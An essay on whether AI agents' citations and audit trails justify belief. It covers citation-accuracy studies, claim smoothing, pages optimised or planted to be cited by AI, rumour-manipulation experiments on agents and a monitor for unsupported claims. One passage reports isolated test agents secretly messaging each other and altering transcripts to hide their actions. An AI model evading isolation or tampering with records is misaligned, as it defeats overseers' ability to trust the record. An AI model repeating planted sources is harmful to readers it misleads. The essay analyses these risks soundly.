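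### Does a good track record justify belief?

A different reply to the argument from identical records comes from reliabilism, a philosophical theory of what makes a belief justified. In *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), Goldman compares wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation, which often produce false beliefs, with eyesight, memory and good reasoning, which mostly produce true ones. He proposes that a belief is justified when it results from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Someone who sees a mountain goat from 30 yards is better justified than someone who glimpses one far away, because beliefs from a close look are less often wrong.

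The process doesn't have to be perfect, so on this theory a justified belief can be false. The believer also doesn't have to be able to produce the evidence. Someone who once had an excellent reason to believe something but has forgotten it may still be justified.

Suppose an agent's reports are right 95 per cent of the time. A reliabilist can say that a reader is justified in believing the next report, even though the same record could have accompanied a false one. The reader might be justified even without a record. This stretches the theory a little, because Goldman was describing processes inside a person's mind and decided, "with some hesitation", to leave out events beyond it. But the reliabilist's reply is correct within limits, since people believe their eyes even though hallucinations are possible.

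The main difficulty comes from Goldman's own account. Good reasoning from false premises often leads to false conclusions, so he asks only that reasoning be conditionally reliable, meaning that enough of its conclusions are true when its premises are true. An agent that quotes its sources accurately and draws sensible conclusions from them meets this standard, and an audit can confirm much of that. But Goldman also requires every earlier premise to be justified, back to the beginning of the chain. If only the last step is sound, he thinks the result may deserve to be called justified in a weaker sense that is not closely related to knowledge. In the case of T, the agent's last step was sound, but the chain began with a false report from a brigade.

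A reader also has to find out whether the agent is reliable. Goldman's theory doesn't require this, since a belief can be justified without the believer knowing that it is, but somebody choosing which of two agents to rely on needs to know. Measuring reliability means comparing the agent's answers with ground truth. This is easy in some fields, such as mathematics, where a program can accept or reject each proof by fixed rules. Ding and colleagues argue that automated discovery is trustworthy precisely when a check of this kind, rather than the model's own judgement, determines what counts. *ProvenAI* (2026), a tool for tracing which documents influenced an answer, likewise leaves correctness to a comparison with ground truth "where one exists", and there is none for what happened in the streets of T that afternoon.

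The operator might instead offer the agent's record on other questions. Suppose the agent has answered 1,000 questions and got 970 right. Of the 1,000, 900 were about election dates and company revenues, and it got 895 of them right. The other 100 were about front lines, and it got 75 right. Its reliability is 97 per cent across all the questions but 75 per cent on those about front lines. It might be lower still for towns that a ministry has declared captured within the past day.

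Goldman recognised that the reliability of a process depends on how broadly one describes it. A process described so narrowly that it fits only one case is either completely reliable or completely unreliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* distinguishes between global reliability, across all or many uses of a method, and local reliability, in situations linked to the one at hand. A reader of the sentence about T needs to know the local reliability, but the operator's 97 per cent is a global figure. Even the 75 per cent may overstate the agent's reliability, because it covers only front-line questions that somebody later settled, and those were probably the clearer ones.

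People may also set out to defeat a method that works well elsewhere. Goldman discusses an imaginary world in which a kindly demon makes wishes come true, so wishful thinking is reliable. He considers judging a process only by how it performs in a "non-manipulated environment", where nobody arranges the world to match or contradict what people believe, but he isn't sure that this is the right solution. If it is, a reader deceived by the flag on the town hall could still have a justified belief, because unstaged footage of soldiers in a town usually indicates that they hold it. The belief would still be false, so it could mislead someone deciding whether to drive into T.

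*The TripleA Principle* (2026) tries to build a track record into databases of scientific knowledge. It uses "auditability" to mean documentation of where and why earlier uses of a method succeeded or failed, which is more than a log of what a system did. Such documentation would help with the local problem, because a reader could look up how the agent had done on similar towns. But somebody would first have to establish which of those earlier answers were right.

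### Audits that check the controls

Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, made the best-known argument that audits can become detached from what they are supposed to examine. His book *The Audit Society* (1997) describes the rapid growth of auditing in Britain and North America from the early 1980s, when medical, teaching and environmental audits joined financial ones and organisations' internal control systems took on a public role. In a 1994 paper with the same title, he wrote that auditors were increasingly inspecting an organisation's system for monitoring itself rather than what the organisation did.

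An auditor of an AI agent could easily do the same. Checking that the hash chain is unbroken, each sentence has a receipt and the operator followed its source policy tests the operator's controls. An operator with excellent controls could still publish the false sentence about T every time.

Power also argued that audits change the work itself, because organisations reshape what they do to make it auditable. Suppose a resident of T sends the agent's operator a voice message saying that enemy soldiers are still outside her window, and asks the operator not to publish or store it. The ministry's statement, by contrast, has a web page, a date and a fingerprint. If auditors judge the operator by the share of claims with a complete trail, leaving out the resident's account would improve the report's audit score but make the report worse.

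The public may then misread the score. In the 1994 paper, Power argued that people expect more assurance from an audit than it provides, and that this suits auditors, who can charge for the higher expectation, and regulators, who appear to be in control. An AI company that advertises its agent as "fully auditable" could benefit from the same confusion if customers think the phrase means somebody has verified the answers.

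In *There is no such thing as audit society*, Maltby (2007) replies that Power leaves out the people who would gain from effective audits, such as employees and creditors who could have cut their losses if an auditor had warned them. She points out that charities, pressure groups and trade unions keep demanding environmental and social audits of companies, which the companies keep resisting. Companies would have little reason to resist if an audit could only make them look good. Even an audit that a company pays for can produce unwelcome results, as in 1997, when Ernst & Young auditors reported lethal dangers to Nike workers in Vietnam.

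Power has conceded some of the criticism. In *The audit society - second thoughts* (2000), he accepts that many of his claims need more empirical support, particularly to show that the explosion of auditing was not just a British phenomenon. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024), he addresses the complaint that he had "sampled on the dependent variable", or picked cases where the effect he described had occurred. His work is therefore poor evidence of how often audits go wrong in this way. It still describes how they can, and an auditor who looks only at an AI agent's log and controls has already begun to go wrong in the same way.

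The Nike audit is a useful reply to Power because its findings concerned dangers in the workplace, not just the paperwork. The equivalent for an AI agent is to check a random sample of its passed claims against evidence from outside the record. A sample of 20 of agency A's 88 remaining claims would probably have turned up about nine false ones, which would have shown readers how little confidence a pass justified there. To check claims about captured towns this way, someone would need to find out who actually held each town on the day.

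## Does a traceable source show that a claim is true?

An auditor who cannot go to T can still trace the agent's citation past the page it names. The sentence "Brigade B controls the town of T" cites a passage in the ministry's statement, which draws on the brigade's report, which traces back to six soldiers on a roof. Each step can fail in a different way, but most citation tests stop at the ministry's page.

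### From the sentence back to the event

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC have collected examples of nearly every kind of break. In 2025, journalists at 22 broadcasters checked how four AI assistants answered questions about the news. The EBU published the results in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), and its companion, *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), sorts the errors by type.

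A citation cannot support a claim if the cited page does not exist. When the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked whether Türkiye is in the European Union, ChatGPT linked to a Wikipedia article on the EU's "Enlargement Goals for 2040". Neither that article nor any official policy of that name exists.

A cited page may exist but not contain the claim. Perplexity reported that the German news programme Tagesschau had called Viktor Orbán's rule authoritarian and illiberal, but the Tagesschau page it cited did not describe his rule that way. The page may also make a slightly different claim. ChatGPT wrote that the French politician Jordan Bardella lacked "experience", whereas its source suggested that he lacked "preparation". The equivalent error for T would be changing "claims to control" to "controls".

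Even if all these links hold, the claim can be false because the page is out of date. Microsoft's Copilot wrote that NATO had 30 members and that Sweden had not yet joined. It accurately cited a CBC story from 2023, but Sweden joined in 2024 and NATO now has 32 members.

The next step is to trace where the cited page got its information. When asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Google's Gemini generated an answer that described the gesture as part of his appeals to white supremacists and other extremists, and attributed this to Wikipedia. The Wikipedia page attributed it to "some media outlets" and cited a paywalled article in Le Monde. The evaluators could not tell who had first made the claim.

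Even an auditor with a subscription to Le Monde would still have to check the link between the event and the first person to make the claim. That person must have been in a position to know what happened, understood it, and reported it honestly. The chain for T fails at this link, although all the earlier links hold.

### Four measures of a trail

Rasheed and colleagues define their four measures of an evidence trail as follows:

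- *Provenance coverage* is the share of claims with a complete path back to a source.
- *Provenance soundness* is the share of citations whose source entails the claim, meaning that the claim has to be true if the source is. Software scores each pair of claim and source from 0 to 1, and a pair passes if its score is above a threshold chosen for the field.
- *Contradiction transparency* is the number of conflicts between sources that the agent reports, divided by the number that exist among the sources it retrieved.
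- *Audit effort* is the average number of minutes an expert needs to verify a claim. Rasheed and colleagues suggest counting the steps and sources in the claim's path as a cheap substitute.

Suppose the agent's report on T makes three claims. For the first, that Brigade B controls the town, it cites the ministry's statement, the news article and the video. For the second, that the ministry announced the capture on Tuesday, it cites the statement. For the third, that the garrison has fled, it cites nothing. Two of the three claims have citations, so coverage is two out of three. Three of the four citations pass, and the video fails because a flag on one roof does not entail control of a town, so soundness is 75 per cent. Contradiction transparency is undefined because it is divided by the number of conflicts between sources, and there are none.

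The agent could raise coverage and soundness to 100 per cent, and make the audit quicker, by deleting the third claim and the citation of the video. But the report's main claim would still be false, and readers would lose the only source that lets them see any part of the town.

Of the four measures, contradiction transparency comes closest to testing whether a source is right, though none of them does. If the agent had opened the enemy ministry's denial, it would have had to tell the reader about the conflict to score well. The reader would then know that at least one ministry was wrong, though not which. But an agent that never looks for a denial loses no points, because the measure counts only conflicts among the sources the agent retrieved.

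Rasheed and colleagues illustrate the measures with two imagined systems that answer the same question from the same four sources. One hides the contradictions between the sources and scores 33 per cent for coverage, 25 per cent for soundness and zero for transparency. The other sets out its reasoning and scores 100 per cent on all three, although its sources are no better.

### What tests of citations have found

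Other researchers have tested soundness more than any other measure, under various names. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) put 303 questions to nine AI search and research systems in August 2025. They split each answer into statements and had a language model judge whether each source supported each statement, making about 80,000 judgements in all. Citation accuracy is the share of citations whose source supported the statement.

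They report citation accuracy of 40 to 80 per cent across systems, but GPT-5 scored only 31 per cent with ordinary web search. It reached 79 per cent in deep research mode, in which it searches at length and writes a long report. Gemini's score is 50 per cent in their table but 40 per cent in their text. The judge was also imperfect, as its verdicts on 100 pairs had a correlation of 0.62 with those of human annotators, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

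Citation accuracy also excludes statements without citations. Perplexity's deep research mode got 58 per cent of its citations right, yet 97.5 per cent of its relevant statements had no support in any source it listed.

Of the 303 questions, 168 were debate questions on contested subjects, such as why alternative energy cannot effectively replace fossil fuels. The deep research modes gave only one side of the debate in 55 to 95 per cent of their answers. A one-sided answer could still have perfect citations, because real pages usually exist to support either side.

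Newer models have not solved the problem. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 130 research questions. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94 per cent of links worked and at least 80 per cent of citations led to a page on the right subject, but the page supported the claim in only 39 to 77 per cent of cases. They call this last measure "Fact Check", which is a little misleading because it compares the claim with the cited page, so a false claim would pass if the page said the same thing.

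More searching made the citations worse. With at most 2 tool calls (searches or similar actions), the cited sources supported 79 per cent of GPT-5.4's cited claims. With up to 150, they supported only 17 per cent. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figure fell from 80 to 58 per cent. Onweller and colleagues suspect that models confuse facts when combining too many pages. Their scoring may exaggerate the failures, though, because it applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including any that the citation wasn't intended to cover.

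Other tests have produced higher scores. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a test called FACT, in which accuracy ranged from 78 per cent for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94 per cent for Claude with search. It also cites a test on 100 tasks drawn from real use of Perplexity, in which the best system scored 65 per cent for citation quality. There is no single error rate for AI citations, because the tests use different questions, models and scoring rules. But in none of them could a reader safely assume that a cited page supports the sentence that cites it.

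These studies all used language models as judges. The EBU and the BBC instead used journalists, who rated 2,709 answers in 14 languages. They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of answers, a significant sourcing problem in 31 per cent, and a significant inaccuracy in 20 per cent. At least 11 per cent of answers therefore had a significant sourcing problem but no significant inaccuracy, so a faulty citation is only weak evidence that a claim is false.

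The assistants differed widely. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72 per cent of its answers, while none of the other three had them in more than 24 per cent. Part of the gap may come from the wording of the test, which told assistants to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Gemini often responded by naming the broadcaster without linking to anything the broadcaster had published. The tests also used the free versions available in May and June 2025, and broadcasters have an interest in how AI companies treat their work. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51 per cent in an earlier round to 37 per cent.

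### Claims stronger than their sources

A source can also support only part of a claim. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) describes a claim as smoothed when the evidence supports some of it but the whole claim is stronger or broader than the evidence warrants. For example, three studies might each find that a different technique makes a program faster, and an agent might conclude that using all three together will keep it fast at any size. Each citation would pass a simple check, although nobody has tested the combination.

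The test for smoothing takes each main conclusion in a report and searches all the cited documents twice, once for evidence that supports it and once for anything that limits or contradicts it. A language model compares the conclusion with both sets of evidence and scores it from 1, for no smoothing, to 5. A score of 3 or more counts as materially misleading. The test covered seven systems and four sets of research questions. On the largest set, 27 per cent of conclusions from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3 or more, compared with 51 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 93 per cent for Gemini's deep research mode.

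These rates may be somewhat too high. A human annotator scored a sample of the same claims and also gave 3 or more to only 62 per cent of those the model had marked as materially smoothed. But the two annotators gave the same score as each other to only 58 per cent of claims.

One likely cause of smoothing was that the agents opened few of the documents they cited. According to their logs, GPT-5.6 Luna opened 95 of 496, or 19 per cent, and relied on short extracts in its search results for the rest. Claude Sonnet 5 opened 34 of 1,458, or 2 per cent. Singha Roy and colleagues then gave both models the full text of the documents they had cited, told them to match their claims to the evidence, or did both. The table gives the share of conclusions that were materially smoothed.

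| | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web search | 29% | 61% |
| With the instruction | 26% | 44% |
| With the full documents | 23% | 51% |
| With both | 12% | 25% |

The instruction works much better when the agent has the documents, presumably because an agent can't mention a qualification it hasn't read. An auditor could use a log to find every sentence whose source the agent never opened and check those first.

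Neither the full documents nor the instruction would have helped with T, because the agent reported the ministry's statement correctly and the statement was false. *DailyReport* (2026), a test of AI search agents on everyday searches, scores the accuracy of references separately from whether claims are consistent with them. The agents did particularly badly on reference accuracy, which suggests that they often rely on poor sources.

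### Pages made for machines to cite

Someone who wants an AI system to repeat a false claim can supply the source. Suppose a supporter of Brigade B sets up a website called the T Regional Monitor and publishes an article falsely saying that the brigade holds the town. He then sets up a second site, Front Line Digest, which repeats the claim and cites the Monitor. An agent cites the Digest. An auditor finds the exact words in the Digest, follows its link to the Monitor and finds them there too. Although the same man wrote both articles, the pages are real and the citations are accurate.

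Chu, Leng and colleagues (2026), in *GEO-Flag*, describe this trick as one misuse of generative engine optimisation (GEO), which means editing pages to make AI search engines more likely to select and cite them. They trained software to recognise pages edited in this way and ran it on 10,095 pages that Google Search and Gemini had returned for 1,000 real queries. It flagged 8.9 per cent of all the pages and 16.4 per cent of those last modified in 2026, up from 7.0 per cent of those last modified in 2024. An AI agent rated 69 per cent of the 6,663 citations on the flagged pages as hard to verify, because the cited sites had little editorial accountability or were difficult for readers to inspect.

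An optimised page can still be accurate. A hospital might rewrite its vaccine advice so that chatbots find it, to everyone's benefit. Chu and colleagues also acknowledge that the 8.9 per cent figure is uncertain. In their tests, the improved detector's false-alarm rate still differed by 11 percentage points between AI-written and human-written pages, so it must have wrongly flagged at least 11 per cent of the ordinary pages in one of those groups. If that group was the AI-written pages, some of the apparent rise since 2024 could reflect more people using AI to write.

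Governments can do the same thing on a much larger scale. The Pravda network is a group of about 150 Kremlin-backed websites that publishes tens of thousands of articles a week, all repeating material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. In *AI and Data Voids*, Sadeghi (2025), an editor at the news-rating company NewsGuard, argues that the network's purpose is to influence search engines and AI models rather than human readers. In March 2025, NewsGuard asked ten leading chatbots about false claims from the network, and they repeated the claims as fact a third of the time, often citing Pravda articles.

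NewsGuard asked only about claims it already knew to be false, so the result does not mean that a third of chatbot answers about Russia are false. The claims come from its private database, which makes the test hard for outsiders to repeat, and NewsGuard sells a product meant to protect chatbots from such claims. The audits are still useful evidence that the chatbots could repeat false claims even when they cited a page.

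It is less clear why the chatbots repeated the claims. One explanation is that the network publishes so much that its claims swamp other sources. A competing explanation is that chatbots repeat them mainly in data voids, Microsoft researchers' term for subjects with little or no reliable information. When nobody else has written about a subject, a chatbot searching for sources will find even a small amount of propaganda.

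Some of NewsGuard's results favour the second explanation. Nearly all the chatbots correctly described the massacre in Bucha as a Russian atrocity, despite the Kremlin's denials, because news outlets had covered it thoroughly in many languages. Several repeated as fact a false story that a Danish pilot, Jepp Hansen, had died in a Russian strike while training Ukrainians. Hansen did not exist, so reputable outlets had no reason to write about him until the story spread. Tests by the Times of London and a Nordic research group also found chatbots especially likely to cite Pravda articles in languages with little reliable content, such as Gaelic and Finnish.

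The two explanations can both be right, since a propagandist has most to gain by publishing where nobody else does. Sadeghi puts more weight on volume. By May 2025 some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda sites but still repeated the same stories from other unreliable sources, which she attributes to how widely the stories had spread. Separating the two effects would require comparing false claims that the network had pushed equally hard but that reputable outlets had covered to different degrees, and she reports no such comparison.

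If volume is the main cause, AI companies should filter out the sites that produce it. If data voids are the main cause, filtering leaves the void for the next site to fill, and it would be more useful for reliable organisations to publish something on the subject. For a claim as new as the capture of T, there will almost certainly be a void for the first few hours, because only people who had a statement ready will have published anything. The EBU found a similar weakness in answers about fast-moving news. 47 per cent of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had significant problems other than sourcing, compared with 9 per cent of answers about how many countries will host the 2026 World Cup.

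### Three reports, or one report three times

A reader who sees the capture of T reported on three websites will probably be more confident than one who sees it on a single website. Whether the extra confidence is reasonable depends on where the websites got the report. Suppose a source affirms a true claim 80 per cent of the time and a false one 30 per cent of the time. A single report then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 divided by 0.3, or about 2.7, and a reader who began at even odds should now be 73 per cent confident.

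Now suppose three sources affirm the claim and are independent. In terms of probability, this means that if the claim is true, one source's report makes another's no more likely, and the same holds if the claim is false. The likelihood ratios can then be multiplied:

$$\frac{0.8}{0.3}\times\frac{0.8}{0.3}\times\frac{0.8}{0.3}\approx 19$$

Odds of 19 to 1 correspond to 95 per cent confidence. But if the second and third sources copy whatever the first one publishes, all three reports appear 80 per cent of the time when the claim is true and 30 per cent of the time when it is false. These are the same probabilities as for a single report, so the reader's confidence should stay at 73 per cent. Further copies would not change that figure, even if all 150 sites of the Pravda network published them.

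Readers often don't know whether sources have copied each other. If there is an even chance that the three reports are copies, the chance of seeing all three is

$$0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.8^3=0.656$$

when the claim is true, and 0.1635 by the same calculation when it is false. The ratio is about 4, which gives 80 per cent confidence. Even a 10 per cent chance of copying would reduce the 95 per cent to 91.

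Sources can lack independence even when none has copied another. Three reporters on different streets might each see the flag on the town hall and conclude that the brigade has taken T. None of them has read the others' work, but the same trick has fooled all three. Comparing the wording of their articles would not reveal this, so an auditor would have to ask what each reporter had seen.

The way an agent chooses its sources matters too. Suppose it looks through ten independent sources until it has three that affirm the claim. It will almost always find three if the claim is true, but it will also find three 62 per cent of the time if the claim is false. A reader who knows only that the agent found three should therefore be just 62 per cent confident in the claim, less than a single report from a source picked at random would justify.

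| What the reader knows | Likelihood ratio | Confidence from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| One source affirms the claim | 2.7 | 73% |
| Three independent sources affirm it | 19 | 95% |
| Three sources affirm it, two by copying the first | 2.7 | 73% |
| Three sources affirm it, with an even chance that they are copies | 4.0 | 80% |
| The agent could find three that affirm it among ten independent sources | 1.6 | 62% |

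A complete log would help greatly in the last case. If it showed that the agent had read all ten sources and seven did not report the capture, the claim would almost certainly be false on these figures, provided the seven were as likely to learn of a capture as the other three. A log helps less with detecting copying, because it records which pages the agent opened, not where their writers got the story. To find that out, somebody has to compare wording and publication times, look for shared owners, or ask the writers.

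The best-known case of many documents resting on one source is the intelligence on Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons laboratories. An Iraqi engineer who had sought asylum in Germany told German intelligence officers that he had worked on them. The Germans passed his account to the American Defense Intelligence Agency, which knew him by the codename Curveball and circulated almost 100 reports from him between 2000 and 2001. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies formally judged that Iraq had such laboratories.

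President George W. Bush later appointed a commission, led by judge Laurence Silberman and former senator Charles Robb, to find out what had gone wrong. In March 2005 it concluded that virtually all the information about the mobile laboratories came from Curveball, and that he was a fabricator. The DIA had seen its job as passing on his statements and had not checked whether he was reliable. On the figures used above, 100 reports from a single source provide no more evidence than the first report alone.

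Other sources appeared to corroborate Curveball's account. In February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell told the United Nations Security Council that four sources had described the laboratories. Curveball was the first. The fourth was an Iraqi major whom the DIA had labelled a fabricator nine months earlier without withdrawing his report. Anyone who traced Powell's four sources would have found real intelligence reports behind them.

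The evidence that exposed Curveball came from outside those reports. After the invasion, investigators in Iraq found that his employer had fired him in 1995, the year he claimed to have started work on the laboratories. The CIA could not question him itself until March 2004, a year after the war began.

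## Can true reports add up to a false rumour?

Curveball's claims stood for years before investigators could check them in Iraq, whereas rumours about breaking news are usually resolved within a day, if at all. For *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media*, Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues (2015) worked with journalists who followed nine news stories on Twitter, including the siege of a café in Sydney and the shooting at Charlie Hebdo, a satirical weekly in Paris. Once people broadly agreed on what had happened, the journalists labelled each rumour true, false or still unverified. Where they could, they also marked the tweet that resolved it.

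Of 330 conversations, 159 concerned rumours that proved true, 68 concerned false ones, and 103 unverified ones. The median true rumour took about 2 hours to settle, and the median false one took more than 14. Showing that something didn't happen is usually harder than confirming that it did, which one good witness can do. But the journalists found a deciding tweet for only 129 of the 227 settled conversations, so the true difference in time could be larger or smaller.

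This gives an auditor a use for the timestamps in a log. Suppose an agent repeats a rumour five hours after it appeared, by which time people have settled nine in ten of the true rumours but only a quarter of the false ones. Of the rumours that people eventually settle, 159 are true and 68 are false. After five hours, about 16 of the true ones and 51 of the false ones would still be open. The chance that the rumour is true would have fallen from 70 to about 24 per cent, only because nobody had settled it yet.

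An auditor who checked only whether tweets offered evidence would not have separated the true rumours from the false. While a false rumour was unresolved, typically 89 per cent of the tweets that took a position on it or asked about it offered some evidence, such as a link, a photo or a quotation. For true rumours the figure was 85 per cent. The people who coded the tweets often disagreed about what counted as evidence, so the small difference means little. News organisations tended to support rumours, sound certain and cite a source, whether the rumour later proved true or false.

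### When nobody can check

Tomer Simon of Microsoft Security, who spent years studying how people communicate in emergencies, suggests that crowds correct rumours only when they can check them. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) compares two crises from his earlier research. In September 2013, gunmen attacked the Westgate shopping mall in Nairobi, beginning a four-day siege. Bystanders, reporters and officials tweeted from the scene, and by Simon's account people checked claims against what they could see.

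In June 2014, kidnappers seized three Israeli teenagers and the military imposed a gag order. Rumours spread on WhatsApp, which didn't show who had first written a message. Officials corrected none of the rumours during the operation, and unverified claims kept spreading. One gained credibility because it was worded like an announcement by the military spokesperson. The Jerusalem Post reported that researchers had concluded gag orders are useless against rumours in the age of WhatsApp.

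Simon offers the contrast as a hypothesis, and two cases can't support much more than that. The crises also differed in country, platform and how much officials said. Westgate isn't a very clean example of self-correction either. *Twitter in the Cross Fire* (Simon, Goldberg and colleagues, 2014) describes two tweets with photos of Kenyan soldiers misidentified as the attackers. Users retweeted them 106 times, 81 within half an hour. The army could presumably have recognised its own men, but the photos stayed up for about two days.

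### Misleading with true statements

The Westgate photos were real but had false captions, so a careful auditor could have caught the error by checking the captions. Paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, is harder to catch. A man selling a car palters if he says it has never broken down on the motorway when he has never driven it there.

In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents fall for paltering. They took 1,090 target rumours (claims that an agent might come to accept) from six of the events in the Twitter study. For each target, software assembled a short feed of posts that made the rumour plausible without presenting it as established. A language model checked the posts against the source material. An agent then read the feed without knowing the target, wrote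 down its conclusions and rated its confidence. After that, it saw the rumour and judged whether the feed supported it.

Each of 14 models did this five times per target. Twelve of them accepted the rumour in more than 65 per cent of runs. The rates ranged from 42.4 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 91.5 per cent for Claude 3 Haiku. In 56 of the 84 combinations of model and event, the agent accepted the rumour and rated its own confidence at 0.8 or more in at least half of all runs.

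One rumour was that a police officer, Ahmed Merabet, was the first victim of the Charlie Hebdo attack. The feed placed him at the scene near the beginning and later reported his death. An agent combined the two reports and accepted that he was the first to die because he appeared early in the story. It had rated its confidence in its reading of the feed at 0.92. But neither report gives the order of the deaths, and others could have died between his arrival and his death.

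Similarly, an agent concluded that there were 13 hostages in the Sydney siege after the feed included a count of 13 people alongside reports about hostages. Zubiaga and colleagues report that the gunman held ten customers and eight employees.

The main explanation is unlikely to be that the models already treated these rumours as true, although they might have, since the events date from 2014 and 2015. In a smaller test on 158 rumours, three models rated the rumour true in 6 to 20 per cent of cases from general knowledge without a feed, and in 57 to 89 per cent with the feed.

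Some of the rumours that agents accepted in this experiment may be true, because the targets include rumours that the journalists had labelled unverified. A high acceptance rate therefore means that agents often believed more than the posts had established. The agents also had to answer true or false, so one that found a rumour plausible but unproven had no good way to say so.

The 1,090 targets must also include many versions of the same rumours, since the journalists had grouped the rumours from these six events into only 240 stories, some of them true. The software composed every feed to mislead, so the rates do not show how often an agent goes wrong when it reads ordinary news.

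The models are older or smaller than the leading ones of 2026, and newer models may do better. Within one family, acceptance fell from 91.5 per cent for Claude 3 Haiku to 76.7 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 42.4 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5. But the problem has probably not vanished. Singha Roy and colleagues found a related fault in much more recent models, which still drew stronger conclusions than their sources supported.

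### Five agents and a judge

Asking several agents did not reliably catch these errors. Hu and colleagues had five agents read each feed separately and counted the rumour as accepted only if at least three agents accepted it. Acceptance was still 59.6 to 75.0 per cent, depending on the model family.

One should expect this when most voters are wrong. If five agents each independently accepted a rumour 72 per cent of the time, a majority would accept it 86 per cent of the time. The observed rates stayed closer to those of single agents, probably because the five agents' votes were not independent. They had read the same feed and tended to accept the same false rumours.

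Another language model then acted as a judge, with access to the original feed and all five agents' reports, including their reasoning and confidence. It still accepted 57.7 to 69.5 per cent of the rumours. Giving a reviewer the whole record was not enough here, although the same fairly small model judged every case and a stronger one might have caught more. Telling agents to reason step by step raised acceptance by 3.1 and 6.8 percentage points in a test of two models on the Charlie Hebdo rumours.

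Simon describes a comparable failure outside a study of rumours. In 2026, while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking abilities, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages. Many acted on the belief that a scoring program would read the transcripts of their work to check that they had solved the task legitimately. The scorer existed, and agents had recovered part of the command that ran it, but it never made that check. The agents got the idea from a document they had read and confirmed it to one another.

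About nineteen of the agents published cryptographic keys, and the record contains several hundred signed messages. As Simon points out, signing a repeated claim could not make it evidence. The false belief also damaged the record, because some agents tried to hide what they had done and altered about 7 per cent of the transcripts that investigators examined.

### Finding the post that persuaded the agent

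If an agent accepts a rumour after reading seven posts, an auditor may want to know which post persuaded it. Hu and colleagues looked for that post in 223 misleading feeds, using six models small enough for them to measure the probability of each answer. They gave a model one post at a time, picked the one that most raised the probability it assigned to the rumour, and removed that post from the full feed. On average, this reversed a verdict of "true" in 15.5 per cent of the feeds, compared with 4.8 per cent when they removed another post at random.

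The chosen post therefore mattered, but its effect depended on the posts around it. Inserting it into ordinary reports about the same event did not consistently make the models more likely to treat the rumour as true.

They then invented small worlds in which they knew every fact, such as the order of events, which let them compare misleading feeds with feeds whose posts did establish the conclusion. The strength of the models' reactions to individual posts varied about as much in the sound feeds as in the misleading ones, and for one model it varied more in the sound feeds. Agents also react strongly to good evidence, so an auditor can't recognise a bad inference from how strongly a post moved the agent. Tools that trace which documents influenced an answer, such as ProvenAI, can lead an auditor to the passages that mattered, but the auditor still has to judge whether those passages justified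 the answer.

### A monitor that looks for direct support

The remedy that Hu and colleagues propose is a program they call Grounded Monitor. Before the agent judges a claim, a language model sorts every post in the feed into one of four groups. A post may establish the claim if accurate, make it plausible without establishing it, count against it, or have no bearing on it. The monitor then calculates how strongly the feed promotes the claim:

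$$\text{salience} = \frac{n_g + n_a - n_u}{\lceil n/2 \rceil}$$

Here $n$ is the number of posts, $n_g$ the number that would establish the claim, $n_a$ the number that only make it plausible, and $n_u$ the number that count against it. The denominator is half the number of posts, rounded up. The monitor treats results below 0 as 0 and results above 1 as 1. It raises an alarm if salience is at least 0.5 and no single post would establish the claim.

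Suppose a feed about T has six posts. Four make the capture plausible, for instance by showing the flag on the town hall. One reports gunfire from the enemy's positions, and one is about the weather. Salience is (4 − 1) / 3 = 1, so the monitor raises the alarm. Now replace one of the four plausible posts with the ministry's statement that the brigade has taken control of T. The monitor raises no alarm, because that statement would establish the claim if accurate, but the claim is still false.

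When the alarm goes off, the agent gets a warning that no post establishes the claim, and it may answer "uncertain". Hu and colleagues tested this with four models on 158 rumours and 80 true claims, using feeds composed the same way for both. The share of correct decisions rose by 11.2 to 29.0 percentage points. When they replaced the real names with fictional ones and generated new feeds, the gain was 5.6 to 13.7 points.

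The scoring makes these gains look more impressive than they are. An agent scores a point for a rumour if it answers "false" or "uncertain", but a point for a true claim only if it answers "true". Since 158 of the 238 claims are rumours, an agent that never answered "true" would score 66.4 per cent. With fictional names, agents using the monitor scored 68.3 to 76.8 per cent, and with real names every model scored lower than that. Agents could also answer "uncertain" only when they used the monitor, and the warning told them to do so if the claim was merely plausible. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the extra option and the instruction to use it. Separating these effects would require offering agents "uncertain" without the monitor.

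The monitor found a post that would directly establish the claim in 38.8 per cent of the feeds for true claims, compared with 6.3 per cent of those for rumours. It still found no such post in most of the feeds for true claims.

Some of those claims may have had good support spread over several posts. For example, one post might give a plane's altitude at 10:00 and another a much lower altitude at 10:02. If both readings are from the same aircraft, together they can establish that it descended rapidly. Neither post establishes this alone, so the monitor would classify each as only making the claim plausible. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest extending the monitor to check each step of such an argument, but they have not yet tested an extended version.

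### Auditing the step between two citations

Suppose an agent writes that the officer was the first victim and cites two posts, one placing him at the scene and one reporting his death. Both posts are authentic, and the agent quotes them correctly. An auditor who checks only authenticity and quotation will pass the sentence, even though the agent added the claim that the officer died first.

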